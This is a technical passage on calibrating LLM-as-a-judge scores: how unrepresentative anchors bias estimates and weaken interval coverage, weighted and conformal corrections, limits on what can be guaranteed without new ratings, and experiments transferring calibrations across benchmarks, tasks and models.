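When unrepresentative anchors bias an estimate, the usual formulas do not widen the interval to compensate, because they measure only how much the anchors vary among themselves. Any bias lowers the coverage of an interval for an average, while skewed anchors can make intervals for single items either too narrow or too wide.

### Intervals for an average

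Suppose a corrected average has a bias B and a standard error s, and its random error follows a normal distribution. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and it contains the true average with probability

coverage = Φ(1.96 − B/s) − Φ(−1.96 − B/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Only the ratio of bias to standard error matters. A bias of a quarter of a standard error costs less than one percentage point of coverage, and half a standard error costs about three.

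With prediction-powered inference and many deployment items, s is roughly the spread of the gap between human and judge scores, divided by the square root of the number of anchors. Suppose the spread is 0.5 and the bias is 0.05, a bias hardly anyone would notice on a 1–5 scale.

| Anchors | Standard error | Bias / standard error | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 1 | 83% |
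| 400 | 0.025 | 2 | 48% |
| 900 | 0.017 | 3 | 15% |

More anchors reduce the standard error but not the bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 900 anchors, it extends only 0.033 to each side, which is less than the bias. The estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error falls a little, from 0.071 to 0.053. But it cannot fall below 0.05, the error that 100 randomly drawn anchors would give, however many of these skewed anchors the team collects.

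A bias of 0.05 is also mild. In the earlier example where the anchors came only from the lower half of the human ratings and the judge's correlation with people was 0.7, the prediction-powered estimate was 0.24 points too low. With 100 such anchors, its 95% interval would contain the true average about 10% of the time.

Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021, and its very narrow intervals had essentially no chance of containing the official figure. The intervals from an online panel of about 1,000 people contained it in 10 of 11 waves.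 Bradley and colleagues calculate that, for one month, the 250,000 responses were as informative as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education, and it had too few people without a college degree.

Bias can also come from reusing a calibration on a different chatbot. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by Youden's J, so it magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two chatbots. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on the first chatbot's answers, which makes J 0.3, and both 0.675 on the second's. If 70% of the second chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 57% of all its answers instead of the 56% that the first calibration implies. Dividing this one-point difference by 0.3 makes the corrected pass rate 3.3 points too high.

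Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated comparisons between two chatbots whose true accuracies differed by five points. Both chatbots shared a single calibration. When J was 0.3 for one chatbot and reached 0.6 for the other, the corrected difference had a larger bias and lower coverage than the difference between the raw pass rates. A variant of prediction-powered inference with separate anchors for each chatbot remained comparatively stable, but it needs human ratings for both.

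### Why a conformal interval needs exchangeability

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof that split conformal intervals reach their stated coverage. For a judge it runs as follows:

1. The team fits the calibration map on one set of anchors and computes the absolute residuals of n others. A new deployment item also has a residual, which nobody can see because nobody has rated the item. That makes n + 1 residuals.
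2. If the n anchors and the new item are exchangeable, every ordering of these residuals is equally likely. The new residual is therefore equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
3. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), leaving ties aside. Setting k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, makes this probability at least 1 − α.
4. The new residual is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest anchor residual, q. The team can therefore find q without knowing the new residual.
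5. A residual no larger than q means that the human rating lies within ŷ ± q.

With 50 residuals and a target of 95%, k is 49 and the coverage is 49/51, or 96%. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's quality, so the intervals for a terrible judge are very wide but still valid.

Only step 2 relies on exchangeability. If the judge makes larger errors on deployment items than on anchors, the new residual will too often be the largest of the n + 1, and coverage will fall below the target. Sheng and colleagues randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves, which made the halves exchangeable, so their coverage figures don't measure the effect of skewed anchors.

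### Anchors that are too easy or too hard

Suppose absolute residuals are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for easy items and between 0 and 2 for hard ones. Half of the deployment items are easy and half are hard, but 90% of the anchors are easy. The team has plenty of anchors and wants 90% intervals.

For any half-width q up to 1, the share of anchor residuals below q is 0.9 × q + 0.1 × q/2 = 0.95q. Setting this to 0.9 gives q = 0.947. In deployment, that half-width covers 94.7% of the easy items but only 47.4% of the hard ones, an average of 71%. If 90% of the anchors are hard instead, the same calculation gives a half-width of 1.78 and average coverage of 94%.

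| Anchors | Half-width | Coverage of easy items | Coverage of hard items | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy | 0.95 | 95% | 47% | 71% |
| Half easy, half hard | 1.60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% hard | 1.78 | 100% | 89% | 94% |

Anchors that are too hard therefore only make the intervals wider than necessary, while ones that are too easy make them too narrow to reach their stated coverage. For an interval around an average, coverage is the same whether a bias of a given size is upward or downward.

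A team that picks clear-cut examples so that its raters will agree is probably choosing easy anchors, while a team that sends raters the most confusing-looking answers is probably choosing hard ones. The effect of taking anchors from one tail of the scores is harder to predict. In Morandi's simulated judge, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.30 for answers with a true rating of 3 and 0.66 for those with a true rating of 5, so anchors from the middle of the scale would make intervals too narrow for the best answers. A real judge may well have less noise on the best answers, if excellent answers are easier to grade than mediocre ones.

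Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. One of their experiments has the same structure as calibrating on a skewed anchor set. They predicted how the Democratic vote in each American county changed between 2016 and 2020, using only counties in the Eastern time zone to build the intervals, as if those had reported first on election night. The ordinary method's 90% intervals contained the true change in only 74% of the other counties.

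### Weighted conformal prediction

If the team knows how the mix of items has changed, it can correct the half-width. Tibshirani and colleagues developed weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift. Each anchor's residual gets the weight

w(x) = how common items like x are in deployment / how common they are among the anchors

and q becomes the smallest value such that residuals up to q hold at least 90% of the total weight. The new item's own weight is part of that total, and the formula treats its residual as infinite because nobody knows it.

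If 90% of the anchors are easy, each easy anchor gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each hard one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each kind carries half the total weight. Residuals up to q = 1.6 include all the easy weight and 80% of the hard weight, or 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 of the total. Weighting therefore gives the same half-width as representative anchors would and restores 90% coverage. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) works through a similar two-group case and also adapts the weights to label shift.

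If only 10 of 100 anchors are hard, the corrected half-width depends almost entirely on those 10. By the rule of thumb for unequal weights, the 100 anchors are equivalent to 36 equally weighted ones. With 40 anchors, of which 4 are hard, a new hard item has 5/45, or 11%, of the total weight. The anchors' finite residuals have the other 89%, which is less than the 90% needed, so the interval for that item is infinite. Unweighted 90% intervals are finite with as few as nine anchors.

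Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test points from the same distribution. When they resampled the test points to create a covariate shift, coverage dropped to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between splits because the weights reduced the effective number of calibration points.

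In practice the team has to estimate the ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration points from test points, then converted its probability p that a point came from the test set into a weight p/(1 − p). This method needs no new ratings and gave 91.0% coverage in their experiment. But their data had only five features, and a less constrained classifier sometimes assigned a point a probability of 1, which produced an infinite weight. A judge's inputs are whole texts, so a classifier is much more likely to separate the two sets with near certainty.

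As with the earlier corrections, weighting cannot help with a kind of item that has no anchors, and the description x has to include whatever affects the judge's errors. If the team weights only by judge score, and easy and hard items receive the same scores, every weight is 1 and coverage stays at 71%.

### A bound on the lost coverage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that if all the anchors come from one distribution and all the deployment items from another, the loss of coverage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two. The same bound holds if the distance is measured between the distributions of the residuals alone. In the example with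 90% easy anchors, 95% of the anchor residuals are below 1, against 75% in deployment. The distance between the residual distributions is 0.20, and the actual loss of coverage is 0.19.

Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that lets every anchor come from a different distribution:

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses in advance for anchor i. The distance dᵢ compares the full list of residuals with the same list after anchor i and the new item are swapped. If the items are independent, dᵢ is less than twice the distance between the distributions of anchor i and the new item. In the example this gives a bound of about 0.36, which is looser because it applies more generally.

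Because the bound depends on residuals, even a large change of topic does not reduce coverage if the judge's errors stay the same. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger and often much smaller. It is the largest gap between the shares of the two distributions that lie below any one value. This measure fits because coverage depends only on the share of residuals below q.

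Being able to choose the weights helps when the judge or the raters drift. If a sudden change happened k anchors ago, and each anchor gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99 to the power k. That limit is 5 percentage points after 300 new anchors but still 37 after 100, so it guarantees little for a team with the usual 50 to 100 anchors. Barber and colleagues tried these weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, where ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of the outcomes and weighted ones covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%.

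None of these bounds is enough by itself to certify a calibration. The team cannot calculate the distances because the residuals of deployment items depend on human ratings it does not have. It can only argue that the distances are probably small.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, separate what a team can learn without new ratings from what it cannot. Their method sorts items into groups, estimates each group's share among the anchors and in deployment, and keeps every verdict that weighted conformal prediction would allow under any plausible shares. The coverage is at least

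1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where δ is the accepted chance that the estimated ranges miss the true shares. The penalty τ is the change in the mix of items within groups, and κ is the average change in how people would rate a given item, both measured by total variation distance. Counting unrated items keeps δ under control, but unrated items cannot put an upper limit on κ.

### What no method can guarantee without new ratings

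Under covariate shift, κ is zero. If the team won't assume that, two impossibility results from 2026 limit what any method can do.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that no method can guarantee calibration. Suppose all deployment items are alike and get the same judge score. In one world people would pass a quarter of them, and in another, three quarters. The anchors and the unrated deployment items are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same estimate in both. That estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. If the pass rates were 0 and 1, the error would be at least 0.5 in one of them.

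Shihab and Afrin show that intervals and prediction sets can escape this problem only by becoming nearly useless. Suppose a method returns a set of possible verdicts for each item and guarantees 90% coverage however people might rate the deployment items. If people would fail every item, the set must include "fail" at least 90% of the time, and if they would pass every item, it must include "pass" at least 90% of the time. The method cannot distinguish these cases, so its sets must meet both requirements. They therefore contain at least 1.8 of the two verdicts on average, and at least 80% of them contain both. The same reasoning with five cases shows that sets of ratings on a 1–5 scale would contain at least 4.5 of the five ratings on average.

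Both proofs are hard to dispute, but they cover the worst case, where people's opinions of the deployment items could be anything. A help desk whose customers ask about parcels instead of refunds, however, has good reason to think that people still dislike rude answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that if ratings of any given item have not changed and the anchors include every kind of item found in deployment, correctly weighted anchors give the same expected loss as rated deployment items would. The disagreement is about whether the assumption of unchanged ratings is believable in a particular case, and a team can test that assumption only by having people rate some deployment items.

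A judge's estimates can become wrong even when the overall pass rate stays the same. In another example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half the items a 25% chance of being good and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are correct on the anchors. If the true rates of the two halves swap in deployment, the overall pass rate is still 50%, but every estimate is wrong by 50 points.

Checking separate groups is more informative. Shihab and Afrin show that the penalty, τ + κ, is at least half of a group's share of deployment multiplied by the change in its pass rate. If a group makes up 40% of deployment and its pass rate falls from 80% to 50%, the penalty is at least 0.06. The team has to allow for sampling error in each figure. Even if an audit finds no change, the penalty may still be large, because errors may cancel within a group.

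### "The flow's coverage is broken"

Morandi says of tail-skewed anchors that "the flow's coverage is broken", where the flow is the flexible, non-linear calibration map, a small neural network. This makes sense if "coverage" means support coverage, but less sense if it means interval coverage, because the flow has no calibrated interval.

Morandi trains the flow to minimise squared error, so the flow learns the average human rating at each judge score but not how widely ratings vary around that average. This contradicts the paper's description of the flow as fitting the full distribution of ratings at each score.

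The only measure of uncertainty for the flow comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Morandi runs the network 40 times on each item with dropout on and takes the standard deviation of the results. This standard deviation averages 0.031 points with 100 anchors and 0.022 with 1,500, while the flow's average error is 0.340 and 0.320. If the errors are roughly normal, an interval extending 1.96 dropout standard deviations either side of the prediction would contain about 11% of the ratings with 100 randomly drawn anchors and 9% with 1,500.

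The dropout spread measures how much the network's estimate of the average rating varies, whereas the error also includes how far individual ratings lie from that average. Morandi recommends the spread only for choosing which items people should check, not as a bound on the error. For a team with tail-skewed anchors, even that use requires the spread to grow where anchors are missing, which the experiments do not test.

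The linear map has one statistical interval for the average rating and another for a single rating, and users have to choose the right one. With 100 anchors, Morandi estimates the residual standard deviation at 0.48. Near the middle of the data, an interval for the average rating would extend about 0.09 points to each side and contain roughly 16% of individual ratings. An interval for a single rating has to extend about 0.94 points to each side. Morandi describes both intervals but does not report how often either contains the reference rating, although the 200 test items would have made this easy to check.

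### Average coverage and coverage in the tail

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the anchor sets the team might have drawn, so coverage with the set it actually has may be lower. With 50 residuals, the intervals fall short of 95% coverage whenever at least 49 of the residuals lie below the true 95th percentile. This happens 28% of the time, even with randomly drawn anchors.

Weighting has the same limitation, as *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) explains, and guarantees for one particular anchor set are harder to get. In an example from that paper, one rare group has a weight of 21 and all other items have a weight of about 0.99. A bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though the group makes up only about 1% of deployment items.

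Even with representative anchors, the guarantee is also only an average over deployment items. In the table above, coverage with representative anchors is exactly 90% overall, but the intervals cover every easy item and only 80% of the hard ones. If the hard items are the worst answers, and the team uses the intervals to decide which answers to withdraw, the 90% figure overstates coverage for the answers that matter most to that decision.

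No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible item. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when items vary continuously, guaranteeing this for all distributions would require intervals of infinite average length. A team can guarantee 90% coverage within each of a few groups by computing a separate half-width for each. In the example, this gives 0.9 for easy items and 1.8 for hard ones. The guarantee holds whatever the mix of groups in deployment, and the average half-width falls from 1.6 to 1.35.

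Each group then needs enough residuals for a finite interval, and many more for a stable width. The team also has to define the groups by something it knows before people rate the items, such as length or judge score. For example, anchors drawn at random from the items the judge scored highest can give valid intervals for deployment items with scores in the same range, provided items in that range have not changed, but they give no guarantee for items with other scores.

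## Experiments: carrying a calibration to new tasks and new models

A team without ratings from deployment cannot measure how inaccurate its calibration has become, but researchers can study this error by calibrating a judge on one benchmark, applying the calibration to another, and comparing the results with labels they held back. Such experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a calibration often still works for a similar model but often fails on a different kind of task. A few labels from the new task usually help more than corrections that use none.

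### Guarantees on a new benchmark

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, let a judge abstain. The judge compares two answers, and the method accepts its verdict only if the judge is confident enough. The user chooses the largest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, here 10%. Like a conformal interval, the guarantee requires exchangeability. The method has three steps:

1. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the method averages its two probabilities that a given answer is better. If the judge merely favours whichever answer comes first, the average ends up near 50%.
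2. The method converts this average into an uncertainty score, which is highest at 50%.
3. On labelled comparisons, each accepted error adds 0.9 to a running total and each accepted correct verdict subtracts 0.1. The method picks the loosest threshold that keeps the total at or below −1.

The margin of −1 accounts for the one new, unlabelled item. A threshold that accepts no errors therefore needs at least 10 accepted verdicts, and one that accepts a single error needs 19 correct verdicts.

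Badshah and colleagues ran four open-weight judges on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks, which they describe as human-annotated. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations, RewardBench collects comparisons from varied sources, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of accepted verdicts that were wrong, as a range across the four judges.

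| Calibrated on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0 | 3.5–5.3 | 7.9–9.9 |
| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3 | 9.8–9.9 | 14.9–20.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2 | 3.8–6.7 | 9.8–10.0 |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three for these judges, and thresholds calibrated on it are far too loose elsewhere. The worst case is Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena. This judge is wrong on only 10.6% of RewardBench comparisons, so a threshold set there can bring the error rate down to 10% by rejecting almost nothing. On Chatbot Arena, the same threshold accepted 98% of the verdicts, and 20.3% of those were wrong, only half a percentage point below the 20.8% error rate from accepting every verdict.

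Calibrating on a harder benchmark instead discards verdicts that could have been kept. With a threshold from MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-32B kept 67% of its RewardBench verdicts, although it could have kept 98% and still met the target. Similarly, anchors that are too easy make conformal intervals too narrow, and anchors that are too hard make them wider than necessary.

Badshah and colleagues write that transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena holds. This slightly overstates the result, because three of the four judges exceeded 10% in the transfer from Chatbot Arena to MT-Bench, though only the smallest judge, at 12.2%, exceeded it by much.

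Random mistakes in the calibration labels had the opposite effect from an easy benchmark. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the labels at random, the error among accepted verdicts fell to 2.2% or less, because the method counted the flipped labels as judge errors and tightened its threshold. The tighter threshold also meant that fewer verdicts were accepted. For the smallest judge, the share of Chatbot Arena comparisons accepted fell from 43% to 1%. Careless raters therefore make the method reject nearly all verdicts before they make it accept too many wrong ones.

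The earlier paper *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offered provable guarantees of agreement with humans, measuring confidence by the agreement among several simulated annotators. Those guarantees also assume that the calibration data represent deployment, so the results above are a reason for caution with both methods.

### Repairing the guarantee without new labels

Shihab and Afrin tested whether weighting could restore coverage. Their judges grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the conformal method returns a set containing one or both verdicts, with a target of 90% coverage. Their method, CS-WCP, allows for uncertainty in each group's estimated share of the anchors and of deployment.

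Suppose hard items make up 12 of 120 unrated items from the anchors' source and 60 of 120 from deployment. The estimated weight for a hard item is 50%/10% = 5. But the 95% intervals for the two shares are about 5–17% and 41–59%, so the weight could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11. CS-WCP keeps every verdict that at least one weight in this range would allow. The actual procedure uses even wider intervals because they must all hold at once.

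The experiments include two sets of 336 transfers. In the constructed set, the source and the target contain the same kinds of answers in different proportions. For example, three small language models supply 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers in one, and 20%, 60% and 20% in the other. In the natural set, the transfers are between seven tasks, such as school mathematics, reading comprehension and summarisation, with eight judges.

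| Method | Constructed: coverage | Transfers below 90% | Average set size | Natural: coverage | Transfers below 90% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, 90% target | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| CS-WCP, 90% target | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary conformal, 98% target | 99.1% | 1 | 1.86 | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 |

The constructed shifts did little harm. Average coverage stayed well above the 90% target, and some transfers would fall below it by chance because each had only 50 to 150 test items. Coverage was worse under the natural shifts. It averaged 88.2%, close to the target, but 128 transfers fell below 90%.

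CS-WCP raises natural coverage to 96.2% mostly by returning both possible verdicts. Its sets average 1.87 verdicts out of two, so it gives a single verdict on only about 13% of items. A team could reach 96% coverage without the judge by returning both verdicts for 92% of items and flipping a coin for the rest, with an average set size of 1.92.

The last row also weakens the case for CS-WCP, because ordinary conformal prediction does about as well on the natural transfers when its target is 98% instead of 90%, with no groups or weights. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that stricter versions of simpler methods are competitive. The advantage of CS-WCP is that it uses the sample sizes to set how conservative it is, whereas nobody would have known in advance to choose 98%.

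They also used 120 labelled items from the source and 120 from the target to look for changes that weighting by group cannot repair. They found that pass rates within groups differed between source and target in 71 of the 336 natural transfers and in none of the constructed ones. The true number is probably higher, since samples of this size miss small changes.

Another approach is to weight the anchors on better features. *CS-WCP* groups texts by their vocabulary, which may have little to do with the judge's mistakes. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, which Noh and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that matching whole texts makes the weights reflect too much irrelevant information. Their method, RoWCI, first reduces each text to a small set of features that explain the judge's errors, then uses those features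 to weight the anchors. They report that its coverage is closer to the target and more stable than that of competing methods when the graded model, its way of responding or the topic changes.

This is sound in principle, but the features have to come from errors the judge made on the anchors. If a new model's outputs lead the judge to make a new kind of error, the old data can't be used to identify the feature behind it.

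### The residual check

The most direct way to find out whether a calibration map still works is to label a few deployment items. Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a formal check:

1. Fit the calibration map on answers from one system.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from the new system, and have people rate them.
3. Subtract the map's estimate from each rating, and test whether the average of these residuals is zero.

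If the average residual differs clearly from zero, the map gives the wrong mean for the new system, and the team should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for it. The team can use this check without knowing why the map failed.

Landesberg and Narayan tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored all the answers. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, rescaled from 0 to 1.

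A map fitted on the first system's answers passed the check for the reseeded model, the new system prompt and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful system, whose answers it overrated by nearly a third of the scale on average (mean residual −0.31). All five systems answered the same prompts, so a team that monitored only changes in what users ask would have missed this failure.

The unhelpful system still came last after calibration, so Landesberg and Narayan kept the ranking and withheld only the score. They also left this system out of their coverage figures, which therefore apply only to systems for which the calibration map works. For those systems, none of the 50 intervals from raw scores contained the true value, while about 95% of the calibrated intervals did. The intervals have to include the uncertainty of the map, because those that treated the fitted map as exact contained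 the true value only 15 to 52% of the time.

The check also detected a judge overrating its own work. On a set of programming problems with unit tests as the reference, GPT-4o mini's average residual on its own code was −0.065, which is small but statistically significant.

### What the check costs

The number of labels depends on how much individual residuals vary and how small a shift the team wants to catch:

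labels = ((1.96 + 0.84) × residual spread / shift)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the stated size. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.47 points on a 1–5 scale, about the same as for Morandi's simulated judge. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points then takes

(2.80 × 0.47 / 0.1)² ≈ 173 labels

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many labels, so a shift of 0.05 takes about 690. A team that checks four systems and wants a 5% false-alarm rate across all of them, as Landesberg and Narayan did, needs about 246 labels per system to detect a shift of 0.1.

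The recommended sample is 50 to 200 labels per system. With the same residual spread, a test with 50 labels reliably detects a shift of 0.19 points, and one with 200 labels detects a shift of 0.09. A test with 50 labels would miss a true shift of 0.1 about two times in three, so passing it is weak evidence against a small shift.

A check can also fail when neither the judge nor the items have changed. If the team fitted its map on 100 anchors, the map's average is uncertain by about 0.47/√100 = 0.047 points, which is enough to make a check with 173 labels fail about 24% of the time. In those cases the map is slightly wrong because it was fitted on too few anchors, and the remedy is to add the new labels to the old ones.

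Errors can cancel and leave an average residual of zero, for example if the map overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of the score. With 173 labels, each band has about 17, enough to detect a shift of about 0.3 points but not a much smaller one.

A team that only needs the mean may do better to use the labels to correct the map's estimate, by adding the average residual to it, than to run a pass/fail test. This is prediction-powered inference with calibrated scores in place of raw ones. With 173 labels, the correction is accurate to about ±0.07 points whether or not anything has shifted. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer to withhold the score by default, because the correction repairs only the mean. Their default is sensible for a team that uses individual scores, but seems too strict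 for one that reports averages.

### When the mix of labels changes

The argument for the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the share of good items changes. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, in which the first answer won about 51% of the time. They varied how often the first answer won among the calibration pairs.

Their continuous calibration map underestimated the true share by 0.14 at 30% and overestimated it by 0.14 at 70%, so about 70% of the mismatch in the anchors carried over into the estimate. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007 throughout.

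When the calibration and test pairs had the same mix, the continuous map was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. The continuous map uses the judge's full score, whereas Rogan–Gladen uses only a verdict and then divides by Youden's J, which averaged 0.41 here. The continuous map is therefore the better choice for a team that draws its anchors at random from deployment, but Rogan–Gladen may be better for a team that has only an old set of anchors, provided the judge has the same error rates on those anchors as in deployment.

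### Comparing two models with one calibration

That condition often fails when anchors from one model are used to compare it with another. Fiedler's simulations, in which the judge's J differed between two chatbots, showed that a shared calibration can make the comparison worse than using the raw scores. Even a fixed difference of 0.05 in J reduced the coverage of the shared calibration's intervals to below 95% at moderate levels of J.

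Fiedler then tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true labels, and a random third of the questions served as anchors.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared calibration uses labels on Qwen's answers only. The last column uses the same total number of labels but splits them between the two models and applies a variant of prediction-powered inference.

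| Subject | J for Gemma / Qwen | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind when it was really 5 points ahead, and the 95% interval, from −49 to −19, left no hint of doubt. Fiedler calls this a sign reversal, but the shared calibration did not cause the wrong sign. The raw verdicts already had it. With one calibration for both models, the Rogan–Gladen formula simplifies to

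corrected difference = raw difference / J

The correction divides the gap between models by J, so as long as J is positive, it can only widen the gap and never changes which model is ahead. In biology, the corrected gap is −12.7 / 0.38 ≈ −33.

The judge got the sign wrong because it treated the two models differently. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives the error in Gemma's corrected accuracy when the calibration comes from Qwen:

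error = (θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J for Qwen

Here θ is Gemma's true accuracy, 0.77 in biology, and each difference is Gemma's value minus Qwen's. Sensitivity was 0.24 lower for Gemma than for Qwen and specificity was 0.05 lower, so the formula predicts an estimate about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 52 points too low, and the remaining gap of about 6 points is presumably due to the limited number of anchors.

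A correct raw comparison proves little, because the judge's errors on the two models can happen to cancel, as they did in law. There the judge passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were right. The shared correction then changed an accurate difference of 2.5 points to 12.6, though the interval was wide enough to include the true difference.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and not sharing a calibration if the two values clearly differ. This would have prevented the mistake in biology but not the one in mathematics, where the 95% interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02. Because that interval includes zero, the advice would have allowed sharing, yet the corrected comparison gave a wrong result with high confidence. Estimating J for each model also requires labelled answers from both, so a team that follows the advice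 has to do much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save.

Separate anchors did better in three of the four subjects, the exception being law, where the raw difference was right by luck. In biology they overestimated the difference, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded the true value of 4.8. The method has no systematic bias when anchors are chosen at random, so an unlucky split of the questions is a plausible explanation. When J is as low as 0.09, the judge adds almost no information to the human labels, so the quality of the estimate depends almost entirely on the anchors.

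These results look less favourable than Landesberg and Narayan's, in which three of four new systems passed. This may be partly because those three were closely related to the original system, whereas Gemma and Qwen come from different developers. The estimators also differ. Dividing by a small J magnifies mismatches that a calibration map would leave at their original size.

### Carrying a map to a new task

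Afrin and Shihab ran the largest test of this kind, with 1,176 transfers between eight tasks, including mathematics, code, summarisation and general knowledge. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters account for 448 of the transfers, four stronger open-weight judges for 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. The other 448 repeat the eight-judge experiment on answers from a second model.

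They fitted each map on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 from another. Two kinds of map matter most here. Both work on log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

- Platt scaling fits a straight line, new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.
- Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a number T, which moves every probability towards 50% or away from it.

The measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse than leaving the judge alone. These are the results for the 448 main transfers:

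| Map | Source of labels | Average Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 items from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab compare a harm rate of 34% for a carried-over map with 9% for a map fitted to 16 labels from the new task. The first map uses Platt scaling and the second uses temperature scaling, so the comparison mixes the effect of new labels with the effect of changing the method. For Platt scaling alone, the harm rate was 34% with the carried-over map and 12% with new labels. For temperature scaling, the rates were 13% and 9%, but their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely, so it is uncertain whether new labels reduced harm for that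 method.

The choice of map matters so much because Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, has an offset, b, which absorbs the share of correct answers in the original task. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope a was close to zero, and the map returned the original task's pass rate for every answer. On a harder task, such a map overestimates how often answers are correct.

The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The raw judges scored much worse than that, and the best map in the table scored barely better. For these weak judges, most of the benefit of calibration came from making them less confident.

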